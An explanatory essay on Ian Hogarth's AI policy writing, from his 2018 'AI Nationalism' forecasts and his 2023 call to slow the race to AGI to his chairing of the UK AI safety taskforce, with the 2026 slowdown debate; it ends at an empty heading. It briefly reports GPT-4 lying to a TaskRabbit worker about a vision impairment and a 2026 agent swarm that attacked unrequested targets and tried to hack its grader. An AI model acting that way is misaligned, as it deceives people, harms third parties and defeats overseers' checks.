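# Ian Hogarth on slowing the race to God-like AI and building AI safety expertise in government

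## Hogarth's background and his 2018 forecast of AI nationalism

Ian Hogarth is a British entrepreneur and technology investor who writes about the politics of artificial intelligence. In 2018 he predicted that AI would set states against each other. In April 2023 he called in the *Financial Times* for a slowdown in the race to build superintelligent AI. Two months later he became chair of a new UK government taskforce on the most capable AI systems. The taskforce grew into the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

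Hogarth studied information engineering at Cambridge and specialised in machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. In 2005 he built a system that labelled breast-cancer biopsies. He also studied Mandarin at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2007 he co-founded his first company, the live-music service Songkick. Slush, a Finnish start-up conference, credits him with taking Songkick to 12 million monthly users as chief executive. He has invested in more than 50 AI companies since 2014, and in 2021 he co-founded the European venture capital fund Plural.

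His arguments use a few technical terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do any intellectual task humans can, including producing new scientific knowledge. Compute is the processing used to train or run an AI system. Researchers measure training compute as the total number of arithmetic operations. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

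### The argument of "AI Nationalism"

Hogarth posted his essay *AI Nationalism* on his website in June 2018, after giving it as a talk for nine months. He predicted that progress in machine learning would produce a new kind of geopolitics, in which states would fund, protect and control their own AI industries. Competition between them would then speed up AI progress and bring AGI closer.

Hogarth's argument starts from how AI might change the balance of power between countries. Commercial uses would create vast new businesses and destroy millions of jobs, so the country that invested most effectively might end up the richest. Cyber tools and autonomous weapons might give military supremacy to whoever invested earliest. Hogarth suspected that the deepest upheaval would come from science, because more general AI would speed up research itself. A state that led in AI might, for instance, be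 the first to build a working fusion reactor.

Hogarth expected governments to step in even though companies knew far more about the technology. He pointed to nuclear power and oil, where states quickly became the main actors and have stayed so. He also expected the shocks to affect countries unevenly. Carmaking was over 10% of Germany's economy and 4% of Britain's, so self-driving cars would hit Germany harder. Only the United States and China had what he called domestic champions, companies that lead the world in AI and have their headquarters at home. He counted seven: Google, Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. He expected other countries to lose jobs to automation while the profits, and most of the tax on them, went abroad. He quoted Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, who foresaw such countries living on welfare subsidies from whichever power supplied their AI.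 Hogarth thought this would amount to a new colonialism. The investor Matt Clifford highlighted the same idea in his newsletter, *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, under the name "AI client states". He called the essay a must-read, though he had also given Hogarth feedback on it.

Hogarth then listed nine things a government can do, roughly in order of how often governments had done them over the previous decade:

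1. Fund research and universities that work on machine learning.
2. Shape standards and regulation to suit domestic concerns and companies.
3. Subsidise venture capital.
4. Invest directly in key companies.
5. Become a major customer of domestic champions, as Chinese national and local governments did with the company SenseTime.
6. Block foreign companies from buying domestic AI companies.
7. Block foreign investors from putting money into them.
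8. Block partnerships between domestic and foreign companies.
9. Nationalise key domestic AI companies.

He expected much more activity towards the bottom of this list within a few years, and there were already signs of it. In January 2018 France had announced that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need government approval, and in March President Trump had blocked a $117 billion takeover of the chip designer Qualcomm.

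Hogarth argued that competition speeds up AI by increasing investment in it. In 2018 Britain planned to spend around £500 million of public money on AI over several years, against a defence budget of £45 billion a year. Hogarth asked what would happen if governments came to see AI as they had once seen the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project went from no employees in 1941 to more than 100,000 within three years. He reckoned that investment in AI might grow ten- to a hundredfold if it followed that pattern. He conceded that more funding does not always produce more progress, but thought it prudent to assume that it would.

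His main example was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for £400 million. Hogarth considered it arguably the most important AI lab in the world, and he asked whether the British government should have blocked the sale, or might even buy the company back. He thought neither major party had an answer. The Conservatives remembered British Leyland, the carmaker whose state rescue went badly, and Labour was focused on railways. Hogarth also estimated that an independent DeepMind would have had to raise close to half a billion dollars between 2014 and 2018 to carry out a similar plan, which he called a tall order for a company without revenue. That estimate complicates the case for blocking the sale, because a veto alone would not have provided the money.

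Hogarth did not endorse the nationalism he forecast. He called it "a dangerous path" and borrowed George Orwell's distinction between patriotism, a defensive attachment to one's own way of life, and nationalism, a desire for power. For smaller countries such as Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea, he recommended a short-term "AI patriotism", in which they would invest in and protect homegrown companies to gain a say when governments settle global questions about AI. In the long term he wanted AI to become a global public good, like GPS or the English language, run by a non-profit body that would be a cross between Wikipedia and the UN. The least developed part of the essay is how the short-term policy would lead to the long-term goal. Hogarth believed that stronger small countries would make the public good more likely, but he did not explain why they would give up their protected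 companies once they had them.

### The State of AI Report

In the same year Hogarth began making dated forecasts. He launched the State of AI Report, a free annual survey of AI research, industry and politics, with Nathan Benaich, who runs the investment fund Air Street Capital. They wrote the five editions from 2018 to 2022 together, and Benaich has written it alone since. Their last joint edition, *State of AI Report 2022*, was the first with a separate section on AI safety. In their launch note, *Welcome to State of AI Report 2022*, they estimated that 300 safety researchers now worked at large labs.

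Each edition ends with forecasts for the next twelve months, and the next year's edition grades them as hits, partials or misses. The scores for Hogarth's editions, as the State of AI Report publishes them, look like this (the bottom row adds them up):

| Edition | Score, counting a partial as half | Hits | Partials | Misses | Forecasts graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44% | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
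| 2019 | 75% | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2020 | 69% | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2021 | 50% | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 2022 | 61% | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| All five | 59% | 21 | 4 | 14 | 39 |

The 2020 edition correctly predicted that the American chip company Nvidia would fail to complete its purchase of Arm, the British chip designer. Other predictions failed, including one from 2022 that an elected politician in Britain, the US or the EU would back regulating AGI labs like biosafety labs, which handle dangerous pathogens under graded levels of containment. None did within the year.

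The State of AI Report grades its own forecasts, sometimes generously. Its *AI predictions for 2027*, which lists all the verdicts, counts as correct the 2022 forecast that investors would put more than $100 million into "dedicated AI Alignment organisations". The evidence is money raised by Anthropic, which works on alignment but is also one of the leading builders of frontier models. The pattern of errors is more informative than the total. In July 2026, the State of AI Report reviewed its 2018 to 2024 editions and found its forecasts about industry 75% accurate and those about geopolitics only 38%, though it had graded just four of the latter. The geopolitics score is more relevant to "AI Nationalism", which is about governments.

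### The forecasts against events up to 2026

Hogarth's most far-sighted comments in 2018 were about chips. He called semiconductors arguably the weakest link in China's AI strategy, noting that the country spent more on importing them than on oil, and he expected tensions around Taiwan and the Korean peninsula to rise as a result. That year's State of AI Report predicted that within twelve months, access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. The forecast was wrong, but by 2022, as the State of AI Report notes, chips were at the centre of US export controls. In October of that year, Washington restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Export controls proved to be the United States' strongest lever, but they are not among Hogarth's nine actions, which are mostly about building up domestic companies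 and keeping foreigners away from them.

His forecast about takeovers has a mixed record. The 2018 edition predicted that the government of a developed country would block an American or Chinese technology company from buying a leading machine-learning company within a year, and none did. The best later case is Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, which Nvidia and Arm's owner, SoftBank, abandoned in February 2022, citing significant regulatory challenges, according to State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*. No government had formally blocked the deal by then. Hogarth had also complained that Britain lacked the power to block takeovers on security grounds. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gave ministers that power and requires notice of many deals in AI. But two of the independent British companies he had named in 2018 as likely targets were still sold to foreign buyers in 2024,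 Darktrace to an American private equity firm and Graphcore to SoftBank.

Washington has not used the last measure on the list, nationalisation, on any of the leading American labs, where it would matter most. Gulf states have put large sums into AI, but mainly through partnerships to build infrastructure, which the State of AI Report distinguishes from direct investment in labs. In 2018 the leading companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on compute, which was small compared with a government budget, so Hogarth concluded that Britain, Germany, Canada or Singapore could in theory compete head to head with the US and China. That premise is much weaker now that the cost of training a single model has passed a billion dollars.

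Hogarth also expected labs to publish less, chiefly to keep dangerous research from malicious users. The 2018 report forecast that a major institution would "go dark" because of geopolitical concerns, and the 2019 edition counted this as correct, citing two cases. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small alignment organisation in California, had made its research private by default, and OpenAI had at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2. Secrecy did increase, but neither organisation gave geopolitics as its reason. OpenAI cited the risk of misuse, which is closer to the reason in Hogarth's essay than to the one in the forecast. By 2023 the trend was clear enough that Benaich (2023) remarked in *State of AI Report 2023* on growing uncertainty about what closed labs were building.

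The most dramatic test of Hogarth's forecast came in June 2026. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Hogarth had predicted that states would take control of AI companies' dealings with foreigners, and the US did so overnight. But he had mostly imagined governments shielding their national champions, whereas here the US used its powers against one.

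Hogarth's most specific prediction failed for a similar reason. He expected Google and Amazon to face no antitrust action at home because Washington would, for now, care more about strengthening its position against China. The prediction held for a little over two years. The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020 and over advertising technology in January 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in September 2023. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In the same essay, Hogarth quoted the oil historian Daniel Yergin on how Washington has swung between promoting the big American oil companies and attacking them. That pattern is close to how Washington has treated AI companies since, and was a better guide than Hogarth's own forecast.

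Whether rivalry between states has sped AI up is much harder to say, because nobody can observe the same decade without it. Hogarth's later account suggests that competition between founders drove progress instead. In *How can Europe build its first trillion dollar start-up?*, Hogarth (2024) describes how Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 explicitly to catch up with DeepMind, and quotes a 2016 email in which Musk says that DeepMind is causing him "extreme mental stress". That race was under way before most governments had an AI strategy. OpenAI became caught up in it, although Hogarth had praised the organisation in 2018, when it was a non-profit, as a step towards AI as a public good. By the time of the 2024 essay, OpenAI was worth over $150 billion.

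### Does talk of a race feed the race?

In April 2019 the New Statesman cited Hogarth's prediction alongside Lee's claim that the US and China were in an AI arms race. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh had warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race to be won could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict, even if the race was not yet real. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, applies this concern to AI nationalism, which it describes as expressed mainly through "arms race" rhetoric that makes AI a zero-sum game. Its main example is a 2021 report by a US national security commission that urged America to win the competition with China. The institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays on national AI policies, adds that at home, governments that treat AI as strategically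 vital tend to spend public money on it and push it into sensitive services, and that claims that this serves the public deserve scrutiny.

Hogarth had already partly answered this criticism. He used "arms race" mainly as a figure of speech for competition in which each side's gains depend on its lead over the others, and he distinguished predicting AI nationalism from approving of it. China's chip fund dates from 2014 and its plan to lead the world in AI from 2017, so essays about the rivalry did not start it. But the distinction does not fully answer the criticism, because making a forecast can encourage what it predicts whatever the forecaster feels about it, and Hogarth had spent nine months presenting this one to audiences that included politicians. He also went beyond forecasting by advising "AI patriotism", and a government that followed this advice would be doing several of the nine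 things on his list.

### Plural and European sovereignty

Hogarth's recent writing extends his complaint about DeepMind to Europe as a whole and shifts the burden from governments to founders and investors. In his 2024 essay, a longer version of one he wrote for the *Financial Times*, he begins by noting that eight of the world's nine trillion-dollar technology companies were American and none were European. He blames a shortage of experienced founders and of what he calls audacious capital, and does not think regulation is the core problem. More than 60% of partners at top venture funds in Silicon Valley once founded or ran companies, he writes, compared with 8% in Europe. He argues that DeepMind sold itself because nobody in Europe would fund it on the scale that Google could. He wants founders to stop selling to American buyers, as Skype did when eBay bought it for $2.6 billion in 2005,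 and universities to take smaller stakes in the companies their researchers start.

Silicon Continent's *Failure Costs*, a direct reply to Hogarth, argues that he has missed the real obstacle. It draws on work by two French entrepreneurs, Olivier Coste and Yann Coatanlem, who argue that capital avoids risky ideas in Europe because failure costs too much there. Coste estimates that restructuring costs a large company the equivalent of two to four months' wages per worker in the US, against around 24 months in France. If that is right, having more former founders in venture capital would have a limited effect, since they would face the same costs when an investment failed.

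Hogarth has a financial interest in his diagnosis, because his fund, Plural, has invested in two companies he praises in the essay, the fusion start-up Proxima Fusion and the defence company Helsing. His partner Khaled Helioui describes the fund's purpose in more openly political terms than Hogarth does. In *Why we invested in Helsing*, Helioui writes of protecting European sovereignty and democratic values, and says that Hogarth was involved with the company from its inception.

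*Why Europe Needs Two Kinds of Digital Sovereignty* (Ballesteros, Laux and Berild Lundblad, 2026) defines technological sovereignty as the ability to make meaningful choices about the technologies a society relies on, without dependencies that lock those choices in. This requires less than self-sufficiency. European governments were moving towards such sovereignty before the Anthropic episode. *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, dates the European Commission's package of measures to 3 June 2026, nine days before the models went offline. The withdrawal gave the case for sovereignty an example that was easy to understand. Adshead (2026), in *Data dive*, wrote of an American "kill switch", and in October Stan (2026), in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*, reported that George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute,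 had called for Britain to have its own AI that nobody abroad could cut off. According to the House of Lords Library, Britain has no explicit strategy for digital sovereignty, though it has tried to build sovereign AI capabilities while working with other countries.

All of this supports the part of Hogarth's 2018 case that concerned dependence, but it is harder to reconcile with his other cause, slowing the race to God-like AI. In the 2024 essay, he regrets that Europe lost its lead in the race to AGI and warns that time is running out to stay in the race for new technology. He does not repeat the call to slow down that he had made in the same newspaper nineteen months earlier.

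## The 2023 argument for slowing the race, and its critics

The *Financial Times* published Hogarth's essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* on 13 April 2023, a month after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The essay begins with a dinner in London, where Hogarth asked an AI researcher how far off AGI was and was told it was possible "from now onwards". He went home angry that a few private companies could make decisions affecting every life on Earth without democratic oversight. Longreads, a website that recommends long articles, called the essay insightful "but also terrifying".

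### The argument and its evidence

Without its anecdotes, the essay has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The leading AI companies are trying to build AGI and are approaching it faster than anyone expected.
2. AI systems become more capable as companies add compute and data, sometimes in sudden jumps.
3. Alignment is an unsolved problem, so nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control.
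4. Money and rivalry stop any one company from slowing down.
5. Governments must therefore step in and slow the race.

Hogarth's table of training compute lists the largest model at 10¹⁶ in 2012 and 10²⁴ in 2022, a hundred-million-fold increase. He gives the unit as FLOPS, floating-point operations per second, but he means total operations, since even the fastest supercomputer of 2022 ran at only about 10¹⁸ operations per second. The error does not affect the ratio. He cites the American bar exam as an example of a sudden jump, with GPT-3.5 scoring in the bottom tenth of candidates and GPT-4 in the top tenth. He also writes that AI could produce 40% of a software engineer's code. By June 2026 it was writing most of the code at major AI companies, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

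Hogarth cites research for the 2021 State of AI Report that found fewer than 100 alignment researchers at the core AGI labs. They made up 2% of DeepMind's staff and about 7% of OpenAI's. These figures were already dated, and more alarming than a newer count. In 2022, he and Benaich had put the number of safety researchers at large labs at 300. Safety is a broader category than alignment, so the real growth may have been smaller than the two counts suggest.

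Hogarth's better evidence is how little anyone understood about AI systems. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists asked whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Emil Konopinski and others showed that this was almost impossible. Nobody can give a similar assurance about a large language model, because its behavior develops through training and its developers cannot say in advance what it will do. Hogarth also describes a test from before GPT-4's release, in which researchers prompted the model to get a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a Captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The test showed that a model could deceive someone to complete a task, but not that it had aims of its own, because the testers had supplied the task.

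Hogarth attributes the race between labs partly to the psychology of industry leaders. From conversations with them, he concluded that they believed success would be hugely good for humanity, had persuaded themselves that the outcome would be better if their own organisation was in control, and wanted a place in history. Investors increased the pressure to compete. In 2012 DeepMind was the only AGI start-up, with $23 million in funding, whereas in 2023 at least eight organisations were raising a combined $20 billion. States added to the pressure, as he had forecast in 2018. Many people at the labs admitted to him privately that they had no way to slow down together, and he believed they would welcome government intervention.

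He could not prove this in 2023, but insiders have since said much the same in public. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

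The weakest step in the essay is the move from AGI to God-like AI. Hogarth renames AGI "God-like AI" because, he says, a three-letter acronym does not convey its enormity, and he defines it as a superintelligence able to transform the world around it. A system that only matches people might not be able to do that. Getting from one to the other would require AI that improves itself without human help. Hogarth lists self-improvement through "reasoning" out loud among the abilities of the largest models of 2022, but he imagines AI that no longer needs people in the process only in his closing lines, and he offers no evidence that it was near.

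Hogarth was right to worry about AI improving itself, and there is now more evidence for this. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Amodei (2026) goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The process he describes is only starting, though, and is a long way from the "infinite self-improvement" Hogarth feared.

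### The Island and the other remedies

Hogarth's boldest proposal is a thought experiment he calls the Island. Experts would try to build God-like AI inside a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks, and all other attempts would be illegal. Companies could sell a system "off-island" only once it was provably safe. He cites CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, as a precedent because it is an intergovernmental organisation that has done research without a profit motive for almost 70 years.

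CERN shows that governments can run a large laboratory together for decades. But its founders did not have to take the research away from companies, because nobody was making money from particle collisions, and they did not ban accelerators elsewhere. CERN also publishes its results, while the Island would have to keep its most important ones secret. The founder of Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, replied to Hogarth in another *Financial Times* column, *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age*, calling the CERN-like agency "a smart idea" but finding it hard to imagine governments creating one quickly.

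The Island is part of a wider scheme with two levels of regulation. Hogarth would treat God-like AI like gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it, and narrowly useful AI like new drugs, which need clinical trials and a regulator's approval. He writes that strict international rules govern gain-of-function research and that moratoria have sometimes halted it. But the best-known moratorium, from 2014 to 2017, was much weaker than the Island, because the US government withheld federal funding from certain experiments without outlawing them. The scheme also has no obvious place for most of the systems that people now argue about, which, like GPT-4, are neither narrow nor God-like.

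Hogarth's other proposals were less disruptive. He wanted governments to regulate access to the advanced chips used for training, and legislators to question AI leaders under oath about their timelines, their security problems and their confidence in achieving alignment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 and Amodei in July, but neither appearance led to a binding limit on what their companies could build. Hogarth also urged the labs to coordinate or merge, citing OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. No such merger has taken place, and competition law is one obstacle to looser forms of cooperation.

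### What the Island would need

A law to create the Island would have to define what it forbids. Hogarth's definition describes a finished system, but a ban has to stop one before it exists. A company could easily evade a test of intent by no longer calling its goal AGI. Testing for dangerous abilities during training makes more sense, but Hogarth argues that abilities appear suddenly, so the tests might detect them too late. Later proposals for an international agreement therefore limit training compute, which inspectors can check by tracking chips. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, because better methods let developers achieve the same results with less compute.

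The ban would also have to hold across borders. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Miotti and co-authors (2023) propose a version of the Island in which an international facility has a monopoly on advanced AI and a moratorium applies everywhere else. They argue that overseers need to watch a model throughout its training and be able to abort the run if dangerous capabilities appear, and that this requires bringing all such work into one place. This is a reason for a monopoly, but the states that are ahead would still have to be persuaded to give up their own programmes.

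Some critics think no such ban could work. Grainger (2026), in *The worst thing we could do with AI right now?*, argues that the world cannot contain AI agents as it has mostly contained nuclear weapons, because the know-how is already public and building an agent doesn't require centrifuges. He is responding to the 2026 calls for a slowdown, and his point is strong for agents that run on existing models. It is weaker against the Island, because training the most powerful models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Theft would be a bigger danger, since anyone who copied a finished model off the Island would not have to train one.

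Hogarth also asks for systems that are "provably safe", yet he describes today's large language models as largely pre-scientific, with behaviour that nobody can demonstrate in advance. If that description is right, nothing would leave the Island until the science had changed, and the rule would amount to an indefinite ban on selling such systems. Drug regulators, his own model for regulating ordinary AI, accept trial evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) similarly writes that careful choices can make the risks of AI very small but never zero. Hogarth could reasonably want a higher standard for a risk of extinction than for a drug, but he does not say how much higher, or who would judge.

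### The pause letter and the question of timing

Three weeks before the essay appeared, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. Hogarth signed it and called it "a valuable first step". He admitted that the letter was controversial, that some signatures were fake, and that some researchers whose work it cited disagreed with it. Skidelsky (2023), in *FrankenTech*, objected that nobody knew what a pause would mean in practice, and that one of the signatories, Elon Musk, was reportedly starting an AI company to compete with OpenAI. Musk's reported plan fits Hogarth's claim that people who fear the race still join it.

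Three years after the letter, Amodei made a deeper objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because there was nothing useful to do with the time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. On this view, Hogarth read too much into the TaskRabbit test.

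This is persuasive as a point about laboratory research, but Hogarth also wanted time for governments to build institutions and gain control of hardware, and neither requires more capable models to study. Amodei himself now writes that extra time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing". That was just as true in 2023, when he was running a company that a pause would have held back.

### Other objections and Hogarth's replies

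The essay quotes some of its opponents, including the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. DAIR had attacked the pause letter, calling existentially dangerous AI "hype" that companies use to attract attention and capital. It wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Hogarth replies that present and future harms overlap, and that an industry spending billions of dollars can afford to tackle both. He also quotes Gebru's advice to build well-scoped systems and not to "attempt to build a God", which he thinks is close to what many alignment researchers say. The two sides do agree on what companies should not build. But his reply about money does not fully answer DAIR's objection, because legislators' attention is scarcer than industry funding.

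The dispute continued in 2026. In *AI will not "launch" again (Intelligence Explosion II)*, Bryson (2026) argues that the real risks of the coming months lie in elections, war, climate change and extreme inequality, and that "AI" is a poor name for these problems. She addresses the wider debate and does not discuss Hogarth. Her argument is about priorities, and much of it would stand even if his fears about superintelligence were justified.

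O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, makes a subtler version of the charge of hype. He observes that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it, and argues that once the public accepts AGI as inevitable, people stop asking whether anyone should build it. This criticism is also aimed at the general debate, and it applies only partly to Hogarth, who insists that people can slow the race and would outlaw most attempts to build God-like AI. It applies more to his term "God-like", which takes the companies' grandest ambitions at face value and may leave a reader more impressed by the product than by the case for stopping it.

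Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on the techniques behind modern AI, mocked the pause letter on Twitter and called people with Hogarth's concerns "doomers". Hogarth does not rebut him, but notes that Bengio signed the letter and places Hinton, who thought extinction "not inconceivable", somewhere between the two. This shows that serious researchers shared Hogarth's fear, but it does not establish that the fear was justified.

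Hogarth often heard American and European researchers worry that if they slowed down, China might build AGI first. He thought the Communist Party was unlikely to let a company build something more powerful than Xi Jinping, and he believed that sanctions on advanced chips would keep Chinese labs from racing ahead of DeepMind or OpenAI. The first of these replies is a guess about what a government would tolerate, and it leaves open the possibility that the party would build such a system itself.

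Hogarth says little about the danger of concentrating power. He objects that a handful of companies are deciding everyone's future, but the Island would give that role to a single institution, and a government or faction that captured it would have no rival. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, counts extreme concentrations of power among the risks of advanced AI and says the options for governing it are all imperfect. He adds that a governance structure must keep its integrity under great strain as AI approaches an intelligence explosion, a kind of strain that CERN has never faced.

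Hogarth was also open to the charge of self-interest. He made his living by backing start-ups and held a small stake in Anthropic, which he admitted was "locked in the same race", even though 42% of its team had worked on alignment in 2021. But he promised to stop investing in companies that contributed to the race, and he supported turning the big labs into a CERN-like organisation. That would probably have made his shares worth much less, so self-interest is a poor explanation for the proposal. The charge is stronger against lab executives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but objects to letting the company that is winning the race set the pace for everyone.

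### The forecasts and the 2026 debate

Hogarth predicted that models trained in 2024 would use up to 100 times the compute of the largest models of early 2023. This looks too high. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1, one of the largest models of 2024 with a published figure. That is 38 times the total in Hogarth's table but only about twice the research group Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which was already on sale when he wrote.

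He also thought that governments had a window "through 2023" to take control by regulating access to frontier hardware, but they did not use it. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report very large training runs. This gave officials information but no control, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The deadline was also too early, since a government could still force a leading lab to comply in June 2026, when the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models.

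Chinese developers have not overtaken the leading American labs, so the prediction about China has held up in that narrow sense. But their best openly available models are only months behind, which limits how long the United States could slow down alone. Amodei accepts this limit, writing that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead if democracies slow by more than their lead. Yet he also hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for alignment research, which is longer than a lead of months allows. A slowdown that long would need China's agreement, and the Island would need it even more because it has no end date.

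Hogarth's gloomiest forecast was that only a catastrophe, probably a major misuse of AI, would wake up the public and governments. The British government was already setting up a taskforce in 2023 without one. Tribe (2026) reports in *Should we put the brakes on AI?* that the much louder alarm of September 2026 followed AI hacking incidents and a warning from a departing Anthropic employee. The incident that most worried Amodei involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets it had not been asked to attack and tried to hack the system grading its work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so this was not the catastrophe Hogarth had forecast, and Amodei treats it as a case of misalignment rather than misuse.

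On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for companies to slow how fast they improve their models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea within nine hours. Their version is far milder than Hogarth's. Amodei wants outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. In November he added a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but he still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, is much closer to Hogarth's Island proposal.

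Opponents quickly repeated the old objections. David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued that adversaries would catch up and dared the companies to slow down without waiting for government. If they refused, he said, their appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the firms they are supposed to restrain. The chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips any hardware controls would have to cover, urged developers to "run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

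China's first response was hostile too, calling the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The US and China have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but reporting incidents is far easier than accepting common limits. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urges Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails, and concludes that it needs the support of both the US and China.

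It is unclear whether Hogarth still wants the Island. His 2024 essay on European start-ups did not repeat the call to slow down, but this is weak evidence that he has changed his mind. The essay was about investment, and by then he was chairing a government body that depended on the labs' cooperation.

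## Building AI expertise inside the British government

In his *Financial Times* essay, Hogarth asked governments to take control of the race. Two months later, the British government gave him a narrower job as chair of a taskforce. It was meant to give ministers their own experts, who understood frontier models well enough to judge how dangerous the models were. The taskforce had no power to slow any company down.

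### The case for expertise inside the state

In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023), Hogarth argued that as AI gets better at writing software, it could make cyberattacks easier, and as it gets better at modelling biology, it could add to the threat from biological weapons. A company that tests its own model for these dangers has a commercial interest in the result, so he wanted a neutral third party to develop the tests, because otherwise "we risk AI companies marking their own homework". Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who appointed him, was still using the same image three years later in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

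Independent testers could just as well work at a university or a charity, but Hogarth argues for employing them in government because it needs to be competent in AI. He quoted Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who said of AI in May 2023 that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth answered that this could not be true if society was to cope with such fast progress. A minister with no experts has to take a company's word for how risky its model is and what a safety rule would cost. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023), Hogarth described a government team able to evaluate frontier models as "a crucial step towards meaningful accountability and governance" of the companies.

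Geoffrey Irving, whom the institute hired from Google DeepMind, writes in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that research at the institute feeds into policy unusually directly. In his first few days he was checking the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024. He also says he had been wrong to think that most safety research belonged inside AI companies, where teams tend to choose from a narrow range of strategies. He credits some of the institute's good work to its being in government, and some to its being an independent research organisation full of talented people. Only the work that benefits from being in government supports Hogarth's case for a state body. Irving has reason to favour the institute, since he remains an adviser to it.

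Building expertise in government does not by itself slow AI development. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth listed the principles of the government's AI strategy, including that "premature or excessively broad regulation can damage innovation". Thirteen months earlier he had proposed outlawing most attempts to build God-like AI. In the report he was summarising government policy, and the two positions are compatible if the ban covers only God-like AI. Still, he was now promising to keep policymakers informed about the technology, whereas in the essay he had wanted governments to control it.

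### A start-up under civil service rules

The government had announced the taskforce in April 2023, before it had a chair. According to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the first £100 million came on top of £900 million for computing, and the taskforce was meant to help Britain build capability faster in foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. This goal was closer to the industrial policy Hogarth had forecast in 2018 than to safety research. By September, his stated mission was to build a research team that could evaluate risk.

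Hogarth's term began on 12 June 2023, and the government announced it six days later in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The government modelled his taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, the small team that secured Britain's Covid vaccines, and ministers promised him the same delegated authority so he could make decisions quickly.

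Hogarth called the taskforce "a start-up inside government", but the department's most senior civil servant remained responsible for the money, the Treasury kept its usual controls on spending, and ministers answered to Parliament. Its access to Downing Street and the people it could recruit set it apart. Its first director, Ollie Ilott, came from the prime minister's private office and had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Hogarth praised his "General Groves" energy, a reference to Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project. Hogarth's project stayed far smaller. The institute had just over 100 technical staff three years after he took over.

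### The progress reports

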